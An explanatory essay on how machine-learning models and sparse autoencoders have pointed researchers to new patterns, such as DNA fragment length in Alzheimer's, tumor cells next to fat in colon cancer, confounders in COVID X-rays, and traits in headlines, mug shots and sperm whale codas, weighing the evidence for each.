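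To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven statistics, such as the median length, for each of 354 regions. This gave 2,478 candidate markers for only 81 people, so some would separate patients from controls by luck. The researchers therefore resampled the training data 100 times and kept only the 11 markers that their procedure selected at least 90 times. They combined these in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. They also built classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, and tested them all on 25 people from a separate cohort:

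| Markers | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, for example, there would be 156 pairs of a patient and a control, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier put about 122 of them in the right order. The fragment-length result is probably better than guessing, since its whole interval is above 0.5. It's less clear that fragment length beats the older markers. If the estimates were independent, the gap of 0.23 between fragment length and methylation would be only about 1.4 standard errors. (A paired comparison might be more decisive, because every classifier saw the same 25 people.)

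The final classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but the classifier could also have failed because the samples came from a different source. A dataset with both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients would help distinguish between these explanations.

Only the link to Alzheimer's was new, and even that had a precedent. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes an earlier study that found different fragmentation patterns in patients and healthy people. By contrast, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* found no significant difference in fragment size between 35 patients (median 167) and 35 controls (median 165). Goodfire's markers measure length region by region, so they could detect changes that don't show up in an overall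 median. The SAE was mainly useful for choosing which of many known quantities to examine.

Goodfire acknowledges that the sample was small and that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the result, since Goodfire sells interpretability services and Prima Mente, its customer, wants to develop diagnostic tests. In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Goodfire promises experimental validation and a further publication, but neither company seems to have published a larger test of the fragment-length markers by early December 2026. The abstract of a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, doesn't mention one. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in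 a clinical study at 15 British sites. Good results there would support the model but wouldn't show that fragment length was the reason.

### Tumor cells next to fat

In research on colorectal cancer, pathologists learned to see the signal themselves. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a system to predict survival from microscope slides of 3,652 cases at the Medical University of Graz. One network located the tumor, and another gave each patient a risk score based on patches of tissue about half a millimeter wide. Nobody told the second network which patterns mattered. For each death in the training data, training increased the quantity

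e^(score of the patient who died) / sum of e^(score) over all patients under observation at that time

If three patients have scores of 1, 0 and 0 and one of them dies, the model's probability that it is the first patient is e/(e + 2), or about 0.58. When the first patient does die, training increases this probability by raising that patient's score or lowering the others', so the network learns to give higher scores to patients who die sooner.

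On two sets of new patients, the system predicted death from the cancer within five years with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.69. Standard clinical information, such as how far the tumor had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in its scores.

To explain the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues sorted the patches into 200 clusters by visual similarity, which they measured with a separate network that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs. The share of each patient's tumor in each cluster explained 73 to 80% of the variation in risk scores. Unlike SAE features, the clusters didn't come from inside the survival model, so that model may divide up the tissue differently.

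The highest-risk cluster showed small groups of poorly differentiated tumor cells (cells that have lost much of their normal appearance) next to fat. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster and 1.03 for patches where the tumor had invaded blood or lymph vessels, a known warning sign. The amount of this pattern alone predicted five-year survival almost as well as the full system did, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.68. It still helped predict survival among tumors in the same depth category, so it wasn't just a sign that the tumor had grown deep enough to reach fat.

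Five of the paper's authors, two of them pathologists, then learned the pattern from 50 example patches and practiced on 50 more with feedback. On 200 new patches, where guessing would give 50%, the pathologists got 87% and 90.5% right, and the other three got between 90% and 95.5%. The clustering supplied the correct answers, so the researchers knew that people could learn the category but did not yet know whether their judgments would predict anything about patients.

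L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists who didn't know the outcomes examined the slides under ordinary microscopes. They recorded whether the pattern was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread. They agreed on 72% of cases across the four categories, and on 90% when the choice was between widespread and everything else. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

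κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each pathologist called a random 20% of cases widespread, they would agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). Agreement of 90% would then give a κ of about 0.69, the value L'Imperio and colleagues report. Earlier studies on standard slides found κ values of only 0.23 to 0.28 for invasion of lymph and blood vessels, which pathologists already assess routinely.

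After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread pattern died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Patients with the pattern in only one place or in several places showed no sign of a higher death rate. For deaths from the cancer itself, the planned comparison grouped patients with the pattern in several places with those who had the widespread pattern. Their death rate was 1.86 times as high (0.95 to 3.62), which fell just short of statistical significance. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 36 such deaths.

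Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as the first known demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. Google helped fund the study and employed several of its authors. The pathologists' ratings predicted how long patients lived, an outcome that didn't depend on any network. This was an important advantage over the test with chess grandmasters, whose answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's moves.

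### Pathologists had found a similar pattern

At about the same time, another group of pathologists described a similar pattern, which they called SARIFA, without using machine learning. They defined it as tumor cells in direct contact with fat cells at the tumor's edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared SARIFA with the cluster that Wulczyn and colleagues had found. The SARIFA definition fitted all 25 of the cluster's most typical patches, 67% of the 175 patches they reviewed, and none of 125 patches from outside the cluster. The model had therefore led researchers to a pattern that was new to most pathologists but that people could notice unaided.

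The human definition may also be more useful than the machine-derived one. Some patches in the cluster showed mucus next to fat, or inflammation that resembled tumor cells. Among 138 tumors without direct contact, 45 had the looser machine-derived pattern, and those patients didn't have significantly worse survival than the rest. The group was small, so the looser pattern could still have a modest effect.

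Evidence for the human-defined pattern has grown. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined seven cohorts totalling 5,932 patients. After adjustment for other risk factors, patients with the pattern died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of patients without it (1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective, and members of the same research group took part in several.

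Other networks have produced similar results. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes a model that found a related pattern of fat and inflammation when predicting whether cancer had spread. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* reports that, among more than 4,000 patients, tumors that a model rated as high-risk were more often in direct contact with fat.

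The biological mechanism is less certain. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues found that two genes involved in handling fats, *CD36* and *FABP4*, were more active in tumors with the pattern. They measured gene activity in bulk tissue, so some of the difference may come from fat cells in the samples rather than the tumor cells. The 2026 review suggests that changes in fat metabolism, the immune response and the surrounding tissue all contribute, but it presents treatments based on these ideas as hypotheses.

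As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker discovered by deep learning that had entered routine practice. The 2026 review still calls for studies that follow new patients over time, even for the simpler human definition.

### Letters and shoulders in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what the networks were detecting. Their first dataset combined 112,120 images without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 images showing COVID-19 cases from scientific papers and websites. A network could therefore classify the images using any consistent difference between the two sources, instead of signs of the disease.

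The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of a positive case were less likely to explain the drop.

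Saliency maps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Since saliency maps can mislead, DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to redraw negative images as positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but they often added or removed the letters as well.

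The researchers then edited the images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image, a position more typical of the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds of the disease. The markers and the patient's position were therefore confounders, which correlated with the diagnosis in the data but were not signs of the disease.

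A test at another hospital doesn't always expose a confounder. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from elsewhere. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the test. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) raises similar concerns about confounders. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and that more data doesn't necessarily solve it.

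### How far each signal has come

| | Fragment length | Tumor cells next to fat | X-ray markers and positioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Moderate, with a wide margin of error | Predicted survival in Graz and Monza | Good on familiar sources, much worse elsewhere |
| Human recognition | Software can measure it directly | Pathologists learned to score it | Easy to see once someone points it out |
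| Independent replication | One test on 25 people | A second hospital, plus seven cohorts for the related human-defined pattern | Other researchers also found confounding, not a link to the disease |
| Biological mechanism | Unknown | Several proposals, none established | None, because the signal came from how people made the images |

A side marker, the letter on an X-ray that shows left or right, would pass many of the tests for telling a real feature from an artefact of the dictionary method. People can recognize it, changing it alters the network's output, and a second network trained on the same images would probably use it too. Doctors rejected it because they knew what the letters were. If a confounder matched no concept they had, they couldn't dismiss it by looking and might mistake it for a new sign of disease.

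The fragment-length signal could come from differences in how patients' and controls' blood was handled. A larger study could reduce this risk by collecting both groups' samples at the same clinics, processing them in mixed batches and hiding the diagnoses from the laboratory. If short fragments in the same 11 markers still predicted Alzheimer's, sample handling would be a much less likely explanation, but biologists would still have to find out why the disease changes how DNA breaks.

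## Finding new patterns in text, images and animal sounds

Researchers who study headlines or court decisions can test a signal against clicks or judges' rulings, much as medical researchers test one against survival. Many collections of images and animal calls have no such outcome recorded, so researchers have had to find other checks.

### Headlines and speeches

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a method called HypotheSAEs for the use that Peng and colleagues recommend, finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. It starts with a set of texts and an outcome, such as which headlines attracted more clicks, and has four steps:

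1. An SAE with roughly a thousand features learns to rebuild the vectors of 1,536 numbers that an embedding model produces for the texts.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the feature activations. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, and the researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
3. GPT-4o describes each feature by comparing ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly. The researchers keep the best of three descriptions.
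4. GPT-4o mini reads texts that played no part in the earlier steps and marks which ones fit each description. A description succeeds if these marks help predict the outcome, after adjustment for the other 19 descriptions and for the number of tests.

A description can predict the outcome less well than the feature it came from. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let the separation of a feature or description be the difference in average outcome between texts that have it and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

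separation of description ≥ separation of feature − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts that lack the concept and that leave the feature off)

Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.30 and is off on 95% of texts, and the described concept is also absent from 95%. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11, so the description must have a separation of at least 0.19. If they are both 0.6, δ is 0.42, which is larger than the feature's separation, so the description might not predict anything. A predictive feature that nobody can describe well is therefore not guaranteed to pass the fourth step.

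Movva and colleagues applied the method to headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 succeeded on the held-out texts, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. The analysis of the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

The headlines came from experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. Mentions of surprise or shock predicted more clicks, as did embarrassing situations. Direct questions to the reader and actions that help a community predicted fewer. Each description predicted clicks only weakly by itself, with an AUROC of at most 0.58, but all 20 together reached 0.69. Although Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the results don't prove that adding a mention of surprise would attract more clicks.

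In the Senate speeches, from 2005 to 2007, criticism of the Iraq war was a strong sign that the speaker was a Democrat, while the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a sign of a Republican. Republicans held the majority at the time, so the phrase probably reflects who was running the Senate more than what the parties believed.

Movva and colleagues tested whether these findings were new by checking whether they added anything to earlier lists. For Congress, the earlier list had 300 phrases typical of one party. The researchers generated 100 descriptions, and 33 succeeded. Of those, 28 still predicted party after the researchers adjusted for the phrases. Adding all 33 raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.74. For headlines, all 15 successful descriptions still predicted clicks after the researchers adjusted for five hypotheses from an earlier study, and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

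By this standard, a finding is new if it improves on an earlier list, even if people would have guessed it. People who followed American politics in 2006, for example, would have expected Democrats to criticize the war. The more useful results make earlier ones more specific. The earlier list linked the words "oil companies" to Democrats, while HypotheSAEs found that Democrats' speeches criticized those companies.

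Later papers extend the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers adjust for background variables when they select features. Otherwise, if a pattern has opposite effects in two groups, the effects can cancel out in the combined data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adds formal statistical tests for large numbers of generated hypotheses.

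Prediction can also reveal patterns that have little to do with the question. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to compare the answers of different language models. It found that malformed characters were 35 percentage points more common in answers from GPT-OSS-120B than in answers from a Qwen3 model. The models may really differ in this way, but the difference could also come from how someone saved the text, much as the letters on chest X-rays came from how technicians made the images.

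### What people saw in mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, asked people to name what a network had learned. The network was trained to predict, from a mug shot alone, whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail a defendant before trial. Its AUROC was only 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, and the photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the researchers could predict. Known influences, such as sex, age, skin tone and how trustworthy a face looks, explained just 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

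A saliency map would have done little to explain the rest. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age. It also couldn't show how a face would have to change to shift the prediction. They therefore used a second network, trained to generate realistic mug shots, to alter a synthetic face in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. Two versions of one man's face had predicted chances of 13% and 41%.

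The researchers left the interpretation of these pairs to 54 participants because they worried about what they call the "Rorschach test problem", in which people project their own ideas onto the images. Each participant saw 50 pairs, guessed which face in each pair was more likely to lead to jail, and then learned the answer. Participants started close to chance and were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% named how well-groomed the person looked.

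To find a second trait, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, then repeated the procedure. This time about 22% of comments described how full or heavy the face was.

Other participants then rated real mug shots for both traits, and the researchers compared the ratings with judges' decisions. In 9,604 cases outside the training set, 23% of defendants were jailed. Defendants whose faces were rated one standard deviation heavier were jailed 2.8 percentage points less often, and those rated one standard deviation better groomed were jailed 2.0 points less often. Adjusting for demographics, known facial traits and ordinary people's guesses hardly changed the link with heavy faces, but it reduced the link with grooming by about half and left it only borderline significant.

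The grooming ratings were noisy, since two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings for these cases, which would give a reliability of roughly 0.64. Such noise usually makes a link look weaker than it is, so grooming may matter more than the adjusted figure suggests.

Both traits were new to the research literature, and apparently to practitioners. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 people at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what influences judges, and none mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. In a separate experiment, volunteers playing judge were more likely to jail people whose faces the researchers had altered to look less groomed or less heavy. This is evidence that the traits affected the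 volunteers' decisions, but the experiment didn't test real judges.

"Well-groomed" is an ordinary concept, and Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce concepts people don't yet understand, because people have to name the results. Everything they measured, including the two new traits, explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest is error, but some could be traits that are harder to put into words.

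### Hiding known labels from a dictionary

If there is no outcome to predict, researchers can hide existing labels and see whether a dictionary finds them. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues did this with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained, without labels, dictionaries of 16,384 features, then tested them on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with hand-drawn outlines of people and objects such as toilets.

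For each type of object, the researchers found the feature that matched it best and calculated its average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect match. The mean was 0.22 for a basic SAE, 0.09 for principal component analysis and 0.03 for a method that sorts image patches into clusters. The best SAE variant reached 0.39. The SAE had far more features than the 256 directions used in the principal component analysis. But the clustering method had as many clusters as the SAE had features, so the number of candidates can't explain the whole difference.

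Beattie and colleagues then trained dictionaries on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested them on ten body parts that biologists had labeled in other photographs. The mean average precision was 0.54, and seven of the ten parts had a feature that scored at least 0.3. The dictionary found common parts more reliably than rare ones.

Their third test was closer to a real search. Some subspecies of the butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, but biologists know small differences in their wings. Beattie and colleagues ranked features by how well they separated the two species:

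selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

A score of 1 means that the feature separates the species perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't separate them at all.

For all three pairs of lookalike subspecies, the top-ranked feature matched a difference that biologists already use to tell them apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. Three to five of the top five features for each pair also matched such differences, according to a co-author who is an expert on the butterflies. One feature was strongly active on an *erato* that someone had mislabeled as *melpomene*.

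Beattie and colleagues don't claim a new discovery and leave the search for one to future work. Their results show that the method can find real structure without labels, which it must do to be useful. But they are weak evidence about the features that match no known concept. The good matches for ten body parts account for at most ten features, and the other 16,000 or so could be a mixture of unfamiliar concepts, fragments and noise.

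Concepts that already have labels are also probably easier to find than unknown ones, because people tend to name things that are common and conspicuous, and the fish dictionary did worst on rare parts. In the ADE20K comparison, the researchers also used labels to choose which of several trained dictionaries to report, which someone looking for an unknown concept could not do.

The butterfly ranking is somewhat better evidence, because it puts known traits near the top, which gives some reason to examine its other entries. The reported range implies that two to four of the top 15 features matched no known trait. These features might be differences that biologists have missed, or they might reflect something like the lighting in the photographs. An expert could test them on new specimens photographed under the same conditions.

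### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales communicate in codas, series of clicks that last less than two seconds. Biologists classify codas by the number and timing of the clicks, and know some types identify a whale's clan. But no one has established what any coda refers to, so researchers had no vocabulary to match and no outcome to predict.

Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, looked for properties that might carry meaning by training a network to imitate whales. They used 2,209 recordings of the five most common types of coda. One part of the network, the generator, made sounds from 95 random numbers and a five-bit code. A second part was trained to distinguish these sounds from real codas, and a third to recover the code from the sound alone. The generator was trained to make codas that the second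 part would mistake for real ones and from which the third could recover the code. Because the code was so small, the researchers expected the generator to use it for the most important properties.

They then intervened on one bit at a time, raising it as high as 12.5 when its value in training had never exceeded 1. At extreme values, each bit's main effect tended to dominate. For 2,500 sets of random numbers, they measured a property Y of the sound, such as the number of clicks, and calculated

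effect = average of Y with the bit at its new value − average of Y with the bit at its baseline value

One bit mainly controlled the number of clicks, along with how regularly they were spaced. This was reassuring, since biologists already consider both important. The network also gave codas with more clicks a more regular rhythm, as real whales do, although its training data included no codas with more than five clicks.

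Another bit changed the average frequency of the clicks. At values above the training range, its effect was more than eight times that of any other bit. A third bit seemed to control how much this frequency varied within a coda. Biologists had not previously treated either acoustic property as meaningful.

The experiment shows what helps a network imitate the recordings, which may not be what whales pay attention to. The generator also copied unwanted parts of the recordings, including faint peaks from other whales calling in the background. The researchers therefore had to treat the acoustic properties as hypotheses and look for them in real codas.

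In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025), Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues examined 1,375 codas from whales wearing recording tags. When they removed the silences between clicks, they could see and hear two kinds of coda. One kind, which they named a-codas, has a single strong band of frequencies, and the other, i-codas, has two. Similar bands, called formants, distinguish the human vowels "a" and "i". In some codas the bands also rise or fall, as formants do in diphthongs. The researchers found the two kinds in different whales and in codas with different rhythms, and compared their labels with an automatic analysis that linguists use for speech.

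The choice of data may make the pattern look more widespread than it is. The researchers excluded 161 codas, including about 50 from three whales with few recorded codas and no i-codas. Those whales may have produced i-codas that nobody recorded, or they may not use the distinction.

Other biologists were more skeptical. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Luke Rendell of the University of St. Andrews calls the comparison to vowels "completely nonsense". He points out that each click consists of several pulses in quick succession, which can create peaks in the recorded frequencies. Two identical pulses 0.2 milliseconds apart, for example, produce peaks every 5,000 hertz, even if neither pulse has such peaks by itself. Rendell thinks the researchers didn't do enough to rule this out. Beguš replies that the team was careful and has found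 the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings, made with different equipment. The team had not published that result at the time.

Stephanie King of the University of Bristol suggests that the difference may come from how alert or relaxed a whale is, and doubts that whales produce it on purpose. Shane Gero, one of the researchers, agrees that it might encode an emotional state. Denise Herzing of Florida Atlantic University thinks the pattern is worth exploring but objects to the word "vowel", because readers may conclude that whales have something like human language. According to the 2025 study, nobody has established a function for the two kinds of coda.

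Later work has found more structure in the pattern but has not shown what it is for. Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, report that the two kinds interact with the traditional coda types, which are based on the number and timing of clicks. This qualifies the 2025 study's argument that kinds and types combine freely. According to ScienceBlog's *Sperm Whales Have Vowels and the Grammar to Go With Them*, the researchers hand-labeled the data, 3,948 codas from 15 whales.

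*The Phonology Of Sperm Whale Coda Vowels* also reports that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas, and i-codas come in distinct short and long forms. If a click at the edge of a coda doesn't match the rest, it often matches the neighboring coda, much as people start to shape their mouths for the next sound before finishing the current one. These regularities make a purely random distortion less likely. But a whale's arousal could affect the length and frequencies of its codas, so King's explanation might account for some of them.

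*Music of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) analyzed 1,952 whale codas with existing audio models. Adding information about the individual clicks to a coda's timing improved predictions of how the whole coda sounds. The last two codas also predicted the next one better than the last one alone. Both results fit the idea that the sound of the clicks matters, but any distortion shared by a whole recording would also make its clicks and codas resemble each other. A more direct test would be to play whales a-codas and i-codas with identical timing and see whether the whales respond differently.

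### Without a name or a label

HypotheSAEs could be adapted to look for predictive features that have no good description. Researchers would test how well each selected feature and its description predict clicks on held-out texts. If the feature predicted clicks but its description did not, even after being rewritten, the feature might represent a concept that is hard to put into words.

The mug shot procedure could detect such a concept because participants learned to tell the altered faces apart before anyone asked them to name the difference. If their accuracy rose in the same way but their descriptions had nothing in common, this would be evidence of a pattern that people can recognize but not easily name. A rediscovery test couldn't provide this evidence because it scores a feature only against existing labels.

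The whale study came closest to starting without human concepts, but Beguš and colleagues still had to choose which acoustic properties to measure. They found effects for three of the five bits. The other two had no clear effect of their own on anything the researchers measured, and raising them further barely changed the overall sound. These two bits may encode very little, or they may control something the researchers didn't measure, such as a pattern in time.
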